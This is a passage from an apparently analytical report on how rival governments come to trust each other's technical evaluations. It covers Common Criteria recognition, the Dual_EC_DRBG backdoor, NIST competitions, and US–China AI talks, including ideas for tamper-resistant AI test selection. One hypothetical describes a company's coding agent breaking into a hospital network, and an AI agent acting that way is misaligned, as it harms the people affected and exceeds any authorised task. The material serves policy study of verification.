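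A licensed laboratory, often a private company, carries out the evaluation. The national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Under SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), the current version of the European agreement, the laboratory gives the certification body a full technical report, including any exploitable vulnerabilities it found. The public gets a shorter report and a security target that leaves out the maker's secrets. A foreign buyer can therefore rely on the conclusion without seeing the attacks the laboratory tried.

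### How countries check one another

Some CCRA members issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them. CCRA's *News and Events* put the number of issuing countries at 18 in March 2023. All eleven countries that have joined or rejoined since the 2014 revision began by only accepting certificates. Three of them (Singapore, Poland and Qatar) later qualified to issue their own.

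To become an issuer, a country has to let others watch its certification body at work. The worldwide and European procedures are similar. Under SOG-IS, there are four steps:

1. The candidate submits its rules, its procedures and at least two past certificates with their reports. It also proposes at least two products for a trial, one of them at EAL4.
2. Two or more experienced countries appoint experts to follow the evaluation and certification of those products. This is "shadow certification".
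3. The experts recommend acceptance or rejection. The existing members must then accept the candidate unanimously, and a single abstention is enough to block it.
4. Other members reassess the body afterwards, if possible at least every five years.

Shadow certification lets the visiting experts see how the candidate reaches its judgements, as well as whether it gets the right answer. Its weakness is different from that of the blind tests for chemical weapons laboratories, because the candidate proposed the products itself and knows the experts are watching.

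Members with doubts about a certification body can ask the management committee to bring forward the body's next assessment, but no court can order the body to improve. Countries that disagree over a certificate try to settle the dispute themselves before taking it to the committee. If the committee can't resolve it either, each country may refuse the certificates concerned.

A country can also withdraw voluntarily. Singapore's agency left the CCRA in June 2015 because it could not staff its programme to a standard it considered satisfactory, although the other members had tried to find an alternative. Singapore rejoined a year later, at first only accepting certificates, and began issuing them in 2019.

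### The 2014 revision

The CCRA originally covered certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012 its management committee proposed a limit of EAL2 for products without a jointly written protection profile. Two countries objected, according to CCRA (2012), but all 26 members ratified the revised arrangement in September 2014. Governments, companies and laboratories now write these "collaborative" profiles together, and certificates based on them can still be recognized above EAL2.

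| Level of the certificate | CCRA before 2014 | CCRA since 2014 | SOG-IS, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1–2 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| EAL3–4 | Accepted | Accepted with a collaborative profile, otherwise treated as EAL2 | Accepted |
| EAL5–7 | No commitment at this level | Treated as EAL2 without a collaborative profile | Accepted only in agreed technical fields |

Suppose a German body certifies a firewall at EAL4, but the firewall doesn't follow a collaborative profile. A Japanese agency should treat the certificate as EAL2, under the rule in CCRA's *Certified Products*. The agency can still read the public report and decide to trust the rest of the evaluation, but Japan has not promised to.

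Members had three years to adapt, and the old rules for renewing certificates ended in September 2017.

### Why recognition stops at the lower levels

Officially, the revision was meant to make ordinary products more secure without making them more expensive or delaying their sale, and to make evaluation results easier to compare and reproduce. Gerald Krummeck, the head of a German evaluation laboratory, wrote more bluntly in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some countries had apparently concluded they could no longer trust other countries' certificates at the levels they used to accept. A later atsec post (2013) blamed the CCRA's management for failing to specify how competent laboratories and national bodies had to be, and how to supervise them.

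atsec sells evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in the higher levels. Speed also mattered. A reader replied to Krummeck that the American scheme was trying to fix a process so slow that evaluators finished work on products that were no longer on sale. Distrust was therefore probably one reason for the lower limit, but not the only one.

Evaluation work also becomes harder to compare at higher levels. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a firewall blocks a forbidden connection, but they may well disagree on whether a skilled attacker could get past it, because each laboratory's answer depends on how good its own staff are at attacking. A laboratory that finds no serious vulnerability may have tested a secure product or may have missed something, and the certificate looks the same either way. SOG-IS acknowledges that written criteria can't cover every eventuality and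 that many cases call for "expert professional judgement".

Governments keep the most sensitive decisions to themselves at every assurance level. SOG-IS allows a member to reject any certificate, even at EAL1, for a system that will protect classified information. This exception suggests more clearly than the 2014 revision does that recognition weakens as the stakes rise, because it applies between close partners and has nothing to do with the speed of evaluation.

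### Higher levels among European states

Some European states nevertheless accept each other's evaluations up to EAL7 in two fields, smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes, according to *International Agreements*, a page by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Smart cards need demanding tests because an attacker can easily get hold of one and take it to a laboratory. The chip, operating system and application may also come from different companies.

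Before a certification body can issue certificates that other members recognise at these levels, it must have been qualified at EAL4 for more than a year and have issued at least three recognised certificates. The management committee can then choose products and ask the candidate to find vulnerabilities in them. It can also send experts to inspect the laboratories. For smart cards, evaluators must follow shared documents on attack methods and on rating the effort an attack requires.

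Belonging to the agreement did not guarantee recognition at the higher levels. In 2010 the French, German, British and Dutch bodies qualified for smart cards, but Spain's was recognised only up to EAL4 and was still applying for the higher levels.

Politics also mattered. SOG-IS was open only to governments in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, and it excluded purely commercial certification bodies. Its members wanted "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations" as well as technical standards.

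The European Union has since moved to a common certification scheme, the EUCC, and its members' national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026. The EUCC gives companies a larger role. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that atsec's certification body can issue certificates roughly equivalent to EAL5 and has approved two of atsec's own laboratories. Those laboratories also need accreditation and authorisation in Sweden and Germany, but a foreign government might still question how independent the certifier is.

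### The same standard in China

TC260 adopted the five parts of GB/T 18336 on 25 April 2024, and they took effect that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted national cybersecurity standardization technical committee standards* (2024). Code of China, which sells translations of Chinese standards, marks the text as identical to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 15408, the formal name of Common Criteria.

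China is not a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The Common Criteria Users Forum page *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists 28 signatories. Eight more countries had joined by August 2025, bringing the total to 36.

A laboratory in Beijing and one in Bonn could therefore evaluate the same firewall using the same text, and Germany would not be committed to accepting the Beijing result. Neither government could tell from the shared text whether the other's laboratory had followed it well, or whether the certification body would have noticed if it hadn't. CCRA members check this through shadow certification and later assessments, and China takes part in neither.

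A difference between editions doesn't explain the lack of recognition. ISO published a new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026, so the Chinese text is now one edition behind. But ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also lists the 2022 edition for EUCC evaluations.

Rivalry alone doesn't explain it either, because India and Pakistan both belong to the CCRA, and India has been an issuing member since 2013. Their membership shows that rivals can sign the same arrangement, but not that Pakistani agencies buy products with Indian certificates.

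China's certification authority has issued its own rules for certifying critical network equipment and security products sold in the country, according to USITO, an American technology industry group in China. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warns that officials can use standards to press foreign companies into reviews that may require their source code. In the 2008 embassy cable, a Chinese official defended such reviews by saying that Common Criteria also required them above EAL4.

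The official had a point about the method, but the CCRA gives companies a choice of where to show their code. An American company can have its product evaluated in the United States and use the certificate in Japan, up to the agreed level. Without such recognition in China, it has to go through a Chinese evaluation to sell a product that needs certification there. A Chinese company likewise needs a laboratory and certification body in an issuing country to get a certificate that CCRA members will accept.

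### Slow profiles, checklists and old versions

The collaborative profiles were supposed to make evaluations cheaper and easier to compare, but writing them was slow. A year after the 2012 decision, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the CCRA's website, none of them collaborative. The first four, covering network devices, firewalls and disk encryption, came out in February 2015, five months later than planned. A profile for databases took 44 months from the first statement of requirements to publication, the same time as SC 42's specification on testing AI. The requirements for an application software profile were ready in March 2016, but the drafters were still consulting the public on a draft in June 2021.

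Krummeck objected mainly to the profiles themselves. He thought products differ too much for any checklist to cover them, and that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". He compared evaluators to judges, who may reach different verdicts on the same case but must explain their reasons so that a higher court can review them. One reader answered that laboratories could keep their freedom and still make their work repeatable if they documented their tests well enough for others to rerun them, and Krummeck agreed. Another reader pointed out that the new approach did not change vulnerability analysis, where some subjectivity was acceptable.

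A certificate also goes out of date quickly, because it applies only to the exact version and configuration of the product that the laboratory evaluated. If the maker fixes a security hole a month later, customers have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one. CCRA members have procedures for updating certificates, and since June 2019 they have archived those older than five years unless somebody has extended them, though five years is a long time for software that changes every month.

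Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said there was little demand for them in Britain, and that evaluating individual products mattered less than good development, sound system design and a quick response to threats. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021. But the CCRA has gained members since then, so governments evidently still see some value in certificates, especially when another country does the evaluation.

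ANSSI has published a separate agreement on recognising "fixed-time" certifications, in which evaluators work to a set time limit. The limit reduces cost and delay, but evaluators with less time may miss more vulnerabilities.

### AI tests at the higher levels

A test of whether a model can break into a network has much in common with an evaluation at EAL5 or above. The score depends on how well the testers bring out the model's abilities, the details could help an attacker, and a mistake could do serious harm. The Common Criteria record suggests that governments will be slow to accept each other's results on such tests, even if they agree on a standard for running them. The classified American cyber benchmark resembles the cases in which even SOG-IS members may refuse a partner's certificate.

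The smart card procedure offers one way to build more confidence. Besides reviewing an institute's paperwork, its partners could choose an open-weight model and watch the institute try to bring out the model's hacking ability. That would show them more about the institute's skill than a certificate or written procedures. But the smart card evaluators also shared their attack methods, which would be much harder for the United States and China than it was for France and Germany.

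Refusing to recognise a foreign result also protects a country less with AI models than with products such as firewalls. A government that doubts a firewall's certificate can decline to buy the firewall. But if another country's institute wrongly finds an open-weight model harmless and the developer releases it, criminals anywhere can download it, whether or not the doubting government accepted the test.

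A country can accept another country's alarming test results more easily than its reassuring ones. If a Chinese institute reports that an open-weight model broke into a simulated network, an American institute can repeat the attack from the transcript, but it can't confirm a report that the model failed to break in the same way. The two governments could therefore agree to investigate each other's warnings promptly but still run their own tests before declaring a model safe.

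## Cryptographic standards: suspicion, rival algorithms and open competitions

People who use an encryption standard have to trust that no one hid a weakness in it. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA could probably predict the generator's output. Six years earlier NIST had chosen its main encryption algorithm, a Belgian design, in an open competition. Experts came to distrust Dual_EC_DRBG but still rely on the Belgian algorithm, so NIST's reputation can't explain the difference.

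### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys. A computer starts with a little true randomness and uses a fixed formula to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys and read the messages.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians have defined a way to add points. It is easy to multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

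1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the result.
2. It multiplies P by s and uses the horizontal coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

An outsider who sees the output can't find s. But whoever chose the points could have picked a number d, set P = dQ and kept d. That person can multiply the output point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the attacker the next secret number, from which they can compute every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do easily.

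*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes an experiment with real security software. The value of d for the official points isn't public, so the researchers substituted points for which they knew it. They could then recover the secret keys of encrypted web connections. With 16 processors, the attack took less than three seconds on one program and up to about an hour on another. The experiment shows that the backdoor would work for someone who knew d, but not that the NSA knows it.

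### How it entered the standards

In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the drafting committee where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in effect the public key for some random private key. He said the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing Q and that he wasn't allowed to discuss that alternative publicly. In an internal draft on generators of this type, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from others, including NSA staff.

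In March 2006 a Norwegian cryptographer, Kristian Gjøsteen, told NIST that the generator's output was biased. NIST could have fixed this by making the generator output fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the backdoor, but it published the standard that June without the fix. It added instructions for users to generate their own points but advised against doing so, and products had to use the original points to get NIST's certification.

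Dual_EC_DRBG also entered an international standard. In 2003, 19 of 24 voting countries in SC 27, the information security subcommittee, approved a draft on random number generators that did not include it. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that did. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. Bernstein and his co-authors call this a takeover. The other countries could read the algorithm, but two Microsoft researchers did not publicly describe the possible backdoor until August 2007.

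NIST still kept the algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, in its standard. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on leaked documents about an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption, and the *New York Times* linked the programme to the NIST standard. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave a more innocent explanation, saying the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow.

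NIST advised users to stop using the generator as soon as the reports appeared and removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence as reasons.

### What the reviewers recommended

NIST also asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had happened. The committee recommended in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its work openly and hold open competitions where appropriate. Under these recommendations, NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to assess and reject it.

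Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who advised the Visiting Committee, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a backdoor. He believed NIST had acted in good faith but should have asked whether the generator could contain a backdoor, rather than whether it did. He thought including the NSA's points would have been a mistake even if they were harmless, because the possibility of a backdoor put people off using the standard. He suggested that NIST could have chosen the points at random in a public "ceremony".

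Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, set out new rules under which NIST would name NSA co-authors, publish comments on its drafts and consider NSA algorithms only after public review. He doubted that better procedures would be enough and put more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST.

### Competitions that anyone could enter

Suspicion of the NSA goes back to the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s. IBM's original cipher had a 128-bit key, but under the NSA's secret influence the standard ended up with a 56-bit key and unexplained changes to some internal tables. Critics suspected that both changes weakened it. The shorter key did make DES easier to break, but years later academic cryptographers discovered a new kind of attack and realised that the changed tables protected DES against it. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell which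 change had strengthened the cipher and which had weakened it.

NIST chose the successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public. It considered 15 candidates from 12 countries, according to Nextgov's *NIST names finalists in AES development* (1999), and invited cryptographers everywhere to attack them. The five finalists included designs from IBM and RSA. NIST judged all five secure enough and chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. It published its reasons in a report, so the losing teams could check the comparison.

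An open competition makes it harder for anyone to plant a backdoor, whereas an agency's good reputation is only a reason to think it wouldn't try. In the AES competition, Belgian designers rather than the NSA wrote the winning algorithm, and rival teams stood to gain by finding a flaw in it. The NSA might still know of a weakness in AES that it has kept secret, but it would have had to find that weakness in somebody else's design.

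NIST used the same approach for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates in 2017 and published its first three standards, which many Europeans helped design, in 2024. In 2022 researchers broke two of the remaining candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, using ordinary computers. SIKE had survived years of public study before two Belgian researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Such failures count in favour of the process because they happened before governments and companies depended on the algorithms.

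Public review can still miss weaknesses. NIST has been considering more signature schemes since a call for submissions in 2022, and one of them, HAWK, passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens it.

### Rival algorithms in international votes

Countries also put their algorithms to a vote in ISO and IEC. Openness helped in some of these votes, but it didn't decide all of them:

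| Design | Origin | What outsiders could examine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA | The algorithm, but not how the NSA chose the points | Accepted in 2005, later discredited |
| WAPI | China | The cipher only from January 2006 | Refused in March 2006 |
| Simon and Speck | NSA | The algorithms, but only some of the design reasoning | Dropped by SC 27 in 2018 |
| SM2, SM3, SM4 and SM9 | China | The algorithms | Accepted between 2017 and 2021 |

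WAPI is a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. China planned to make it compulsory for wireless equipment from 2004, but postponed this after American objections. WAPI's cipher was secret at first, so foreign manufacturers had to work with selected Chinese companies to use it. China published the cipher only about two months before national standards bodies voted on whether to make WAPI an international standard. They rejected it and approved a rival amendment from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair.

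The cipher inside WAPI is now called SM4, and ISO and IEC added it to an international standard in 2021. By then cryptographers had been able to study it for 15 years, which probably helped. SM4 was also easier to accept because the standard lists several ciphers side by side, so countries could accept it without giving up AES. WAPI had been competing with the IEEE design to secure the same wireless networks.

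Simon and Speck, which the NSA published in 2013, are small ciphers for devices with little computing power. Kelsey named them as the kind of design the agency should take to conferences and standards organisations. When the United States proposed them in SC 27, experts from several countries, including allies such as Germany and Japan, resisted. They wanted a fuller explanation of the design, and some remembered Dual_EC_DRBG. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers, and the NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but SC 27 still dropped the proposal in April 2018. Another ISO and IEC subcommittee accepted both ciphers for radio tags later that year.

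Publication therefore didn't make up for the NSA's history. The experts may have rejected two sound ciphers, but they had others to choose from, so the mistake would have done them little harm.

China is also looking for its own post-quantum algorithms, although it could examine and adopt NIST's. Chinese cryptographers held a national competition that ended in 2020. In February 2025 the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards in Beijing invited proposals worldwide for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. By late 2026 it did not appear to have announced any winners. The openness of NIST's process evidently did not persuade China to rely on the results, perhaps because the government wants to control its encryption as well as trust it. If China publishes the candidates, the attacks on them and the reasons for its choice, foreign cryptographers will be able to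 judge that choice.

### Where the seeds came from

In 2000 NIST recommended a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. A public formula generates each of the suspected curves from a starting number called a seed, and the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them. Because the formula scrambles the seed, the NSA could not choose a curve directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that Dual_EC_DRBG gave people good reason to worry about this.

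The best-known explanation came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He recalled making the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten the exact words. Amateurs tried to find the sentence without success.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda had offered a reward for the solution three years earlier, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. He checked Anthropic's claim with his own program, which produced the published seeds. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the program starts from a time on 16 August 1997 and reaches the right seed on the 1,842nd attempt.

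The discovery greatly reduces the number of seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after that second, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) choices. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, compares this with a theoretical method of planting a weak curve that would have used about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many.

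Someone with a billion choices could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million. However, cryptographers have studied the NIST curves for more than 25 years and would probably have noticed such a common weakness. No one has explained why whoever generated the seeds skipped about half of the usable ones. For P-256, for example, the 876th attempt would also have worked.

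Solinas seems to have been honest but wrong about how he made the seeds. More testimony from the NSA might only have made his mistaken account more convincing. A short program that anyone can run did much more to settle the matter.

### Secret questions and secret thresholds

A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as users keep their keys secret. An AI test needs some secrecy so that developers can't train their models on the questions, but the test's writers could also use that secrecy to bias the results.

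Suppose two models can each solve half of a very large pool of questions. Each model always solves the same ones, and whether one model can solve a question is unrelated to whether the other can. If an institute draws 100 questions at random, its own country's model will lead by at least 15 percentage points in about one draw in 50. If the institute secretly makes 50 draws, it has almost a two-in-three chance of finding at least one set with a lead that large. It could then publish those questions and, as with hand-picked benchmarks, foreign laboratories would confirm the lead.

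Publishing the random seed for the draw wouldn't solve this, because the institute could have tried 50 seeds and kept the one it preferred. The same suspicion surrounded the elliptic curves. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, note that the difficulty of sabotaging a curve standard depends on the criteria the public uses to accept a curve. The two sides should therefore agree on the rule for choosing questions before either knows which questions it will select.

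They could do this with a version of Felten's ceremony. Each institute picks a long random number and publishes its hash, a digital fingerprint that commits it to the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to make the seed. Neither can steer the draw as long as both reveal their numbers.

The pool's owner could keep the questions secret while the test is in use, publishing a hash of them all before the draw and the questions themselves once the test is retired. Outsiders could then check that nobody had changed the questions, but they could not judge whether the questions were fair until the release. Each side could write half of the questions to reduce that problem.

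A government could commit to a secret threshold in the same way. It would have to attach a long random number to the threshold before calculating the hash, or anyone could find the threshold by trying every score from 0 to 100. When it later revealed both numbers, other countries could check that it hadn't moved the threshold to clear an American model or fail a Chinese one. They would still need to see the test to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

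An open competition would suit the parts of a test that don't need to be secret. Teams from several countries could submit software for bringing out an open-weight model's abilities, and look for ways to cheat under one another's scoring rules. Speed would be a problem. The AES competition took about two years to choose a winner from 15 candidates, and after that long, software written for the first models might be useless for the newest ones.

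Outsiders have none of these checks on the classified American cyber benchmark. American officials may have good reasons for secrecy, as the NSA apparently did when it strengthened the tables in DES, but a Chinese official has no way to tell. This matters little while the United States uses the benchmark only for its own decisions, but it would matter much more if Washington wanted Beijing to act on a warning based on it.

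## The US–China AI dialogue and proposals for a technical channel

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare notes on testing advanced AI models before release. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI two and a half years earlier. Neither has said who would compare the tests or appears to have given a role to NIST, CAISI or TC260.

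### Geneva and Beijing

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge rather than its arms control department. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, but neither mentioned testing models before release.

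In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. By then the Geneva channel had lapsed with the change of American president.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Asia Society, China announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments' accounts of the whole summit also differed, with the White House presenting a package of practical deals and Beijing a doctrine for the relationship. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful,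 writing that the summit had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Neither government seems to have mentioned testing AI before release.

By July the expected agenda for Xi's return visit included the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators doubted American motives. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining an advantage.

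### One agreement, two names

The September agreement grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism (ifeng, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

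At the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "in November 2026".

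The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither the State Council's announcement nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term. The governments therefore still had no shared term even for the subject of their dialogue. This probably does little harm as long as the negotiators know what the other side means, but it could cause trouble in a written test procedure.

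Neither announcement mentioned testing before release. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The incident channel needs shared terms more urgently. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company finds that its coding agent has broken into an American hospital's network but copied nothing. The company might call this a software fault, while the US government might call it an attack. The two governments would have to decide beforehand whether a break-in counts as an incident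 even if it does no damage.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they have to use such a line. They don't seem to have formed that habit yet. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge but didn't name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

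### Testing reaches the agenda

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could range from swapping manuals that are already public to running the same test and comparing the results. In September, the US president had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

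Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he described a narrower agreement that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has both versions. An AI system that picks targets on its own during an operation already under way would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

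China's foreign ministry gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to jointly prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. The ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Neither side's reported account mentions testing before release, although Bessent had raised it nine days earlier.

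As of 5 December, there seemed to be no public report that the dialogue had held its November round. The round may have taken place privately, or the leaders' meeting may have replaced it. An online Brookings event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), was still about how the two countries would proceed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

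### Experts without authority, authority without experts

Asia Society thinks bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle to the dialogue than mistrust. To reach a lasting agreement on advanced AI, a government has to evaluate models, review national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and get political approval. Different institutions handle these tasks in both countries. The institutions that know most about testing usually have no authority to make decisions, which belongs to institutions without the skills to test models.

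| Institution | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | The government's largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models | Power to license a model or stop its release |
| Treasury (US) | Control of the trade talks and a secretary close to the president | A large staff or much history in AI |
| NSA (US) | Technical skill and influence over other agencies | A natural place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
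| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Power over public AI services | A specialised evaluator of advanced models |
| Foreign ministry (China) | The job of representing China abroad | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Published tests of advanced models | Authority to negotiate |

In the September talks, a finance official and a vice-premier responsible for trade negotiated a channel for technical emergencies. Negotiating through trade officials brings AI to the attention of powerful people, but it also ties the subject to tariffs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A dispute over chips could easily stall an unrelated technical exchange.

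Asia Society also uses the argument to explain why the Geneva channel ended. It says the generalist diplomats and security officials who staffed the channel had neither technical skill nor authority over advanced models. This is plausible, but one case can't establish it. The new administration had different views on AI safety and might have dropped a channel staffed by engineers just as quickly.

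Older fields also suggest that the gap matters less for some kinds of work. NIST and its Chinese counterpart compare their kilogram standards, although neither can tell a regulator to accept the other's certificates. In Common Criteria, licensed laboratories run the tests and national bodies take responsibility for the results. Two AI testing laboratories could likewise compare scores without any power over AI companies. They would still need permission, and someone senior enough to renew it when relations get worse. Acting on the other side's results would require much more authority.

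### CnAISDA, a network opposite an agency

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, looks like the closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. According to Asia Society, its senior backers include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University. CnAISDA connects existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, and two government-linked research bodies, CAICT and CCID. The association doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do.

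This makes it hard for the two sides to name equivalent contacts. If CAISI wanted to know why a score in Shanghai was ten points lower than its own, it would have to ask Shanghai AI Laboratory, because the association wouldn't have the transcripts. If CAISI wanted the Chinese side to commit to a test procedure, the laboratory could commit only itself, and another member of the association could use a different procedure without breaking any promise.

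The choice of member also has legal and political consequences. In 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations, so Asia Society thinks the academy's participation would be awkward. CAICT has closer links to the state than a university institute does, which would give what it says more weight in Beijing but might make Americans more suspicious.

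A network does have some advantages, since China can send experts on biology to one meeting and experts on loss of control to another, and an institute can talk to foreigners without appearing to speak for the government. Asia Society thinks the dialogue might lead China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of members with more authority, and would welcome that. It is also watching whether China sends Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations, as a sign of how China will approach the talks.

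The American side has also become less settled. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A Chinese institute looking for an American counterpart might reasonably wonder who could sign an agreement for the United States.

### Unofficial talks

Unofficial talks between experts have gone on longer than the official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one unofficial dialogue about AI and national security to discuss both countries' concerns about cyber and biological risks. He joined that dialogue about five years before the official talks in Geneva. Yao and another Chinese scientist, Zhang Yaqin, have signed joint statements with Western researchers on red lines for AI.

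In December 2024, an unofficial group of American, Chinese and other experts published model practices for testing military AI. Although the subject is sensitive, people can discuss how to test a weapon without revealing what it can do, just as the OPCW's rules for chemical laboratories don't explain how to make nerve gas. But because the text is unofficial, neither military has to follow it or show the other its results.

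The group's work is therefore better evidence that experts can write such a text together than that their governments would use it. Officials could still use the document as a first draft, but they would then have to decide whether to apply it only at home or also show the other country some evidence that they had applied it.

### What rivals could work on

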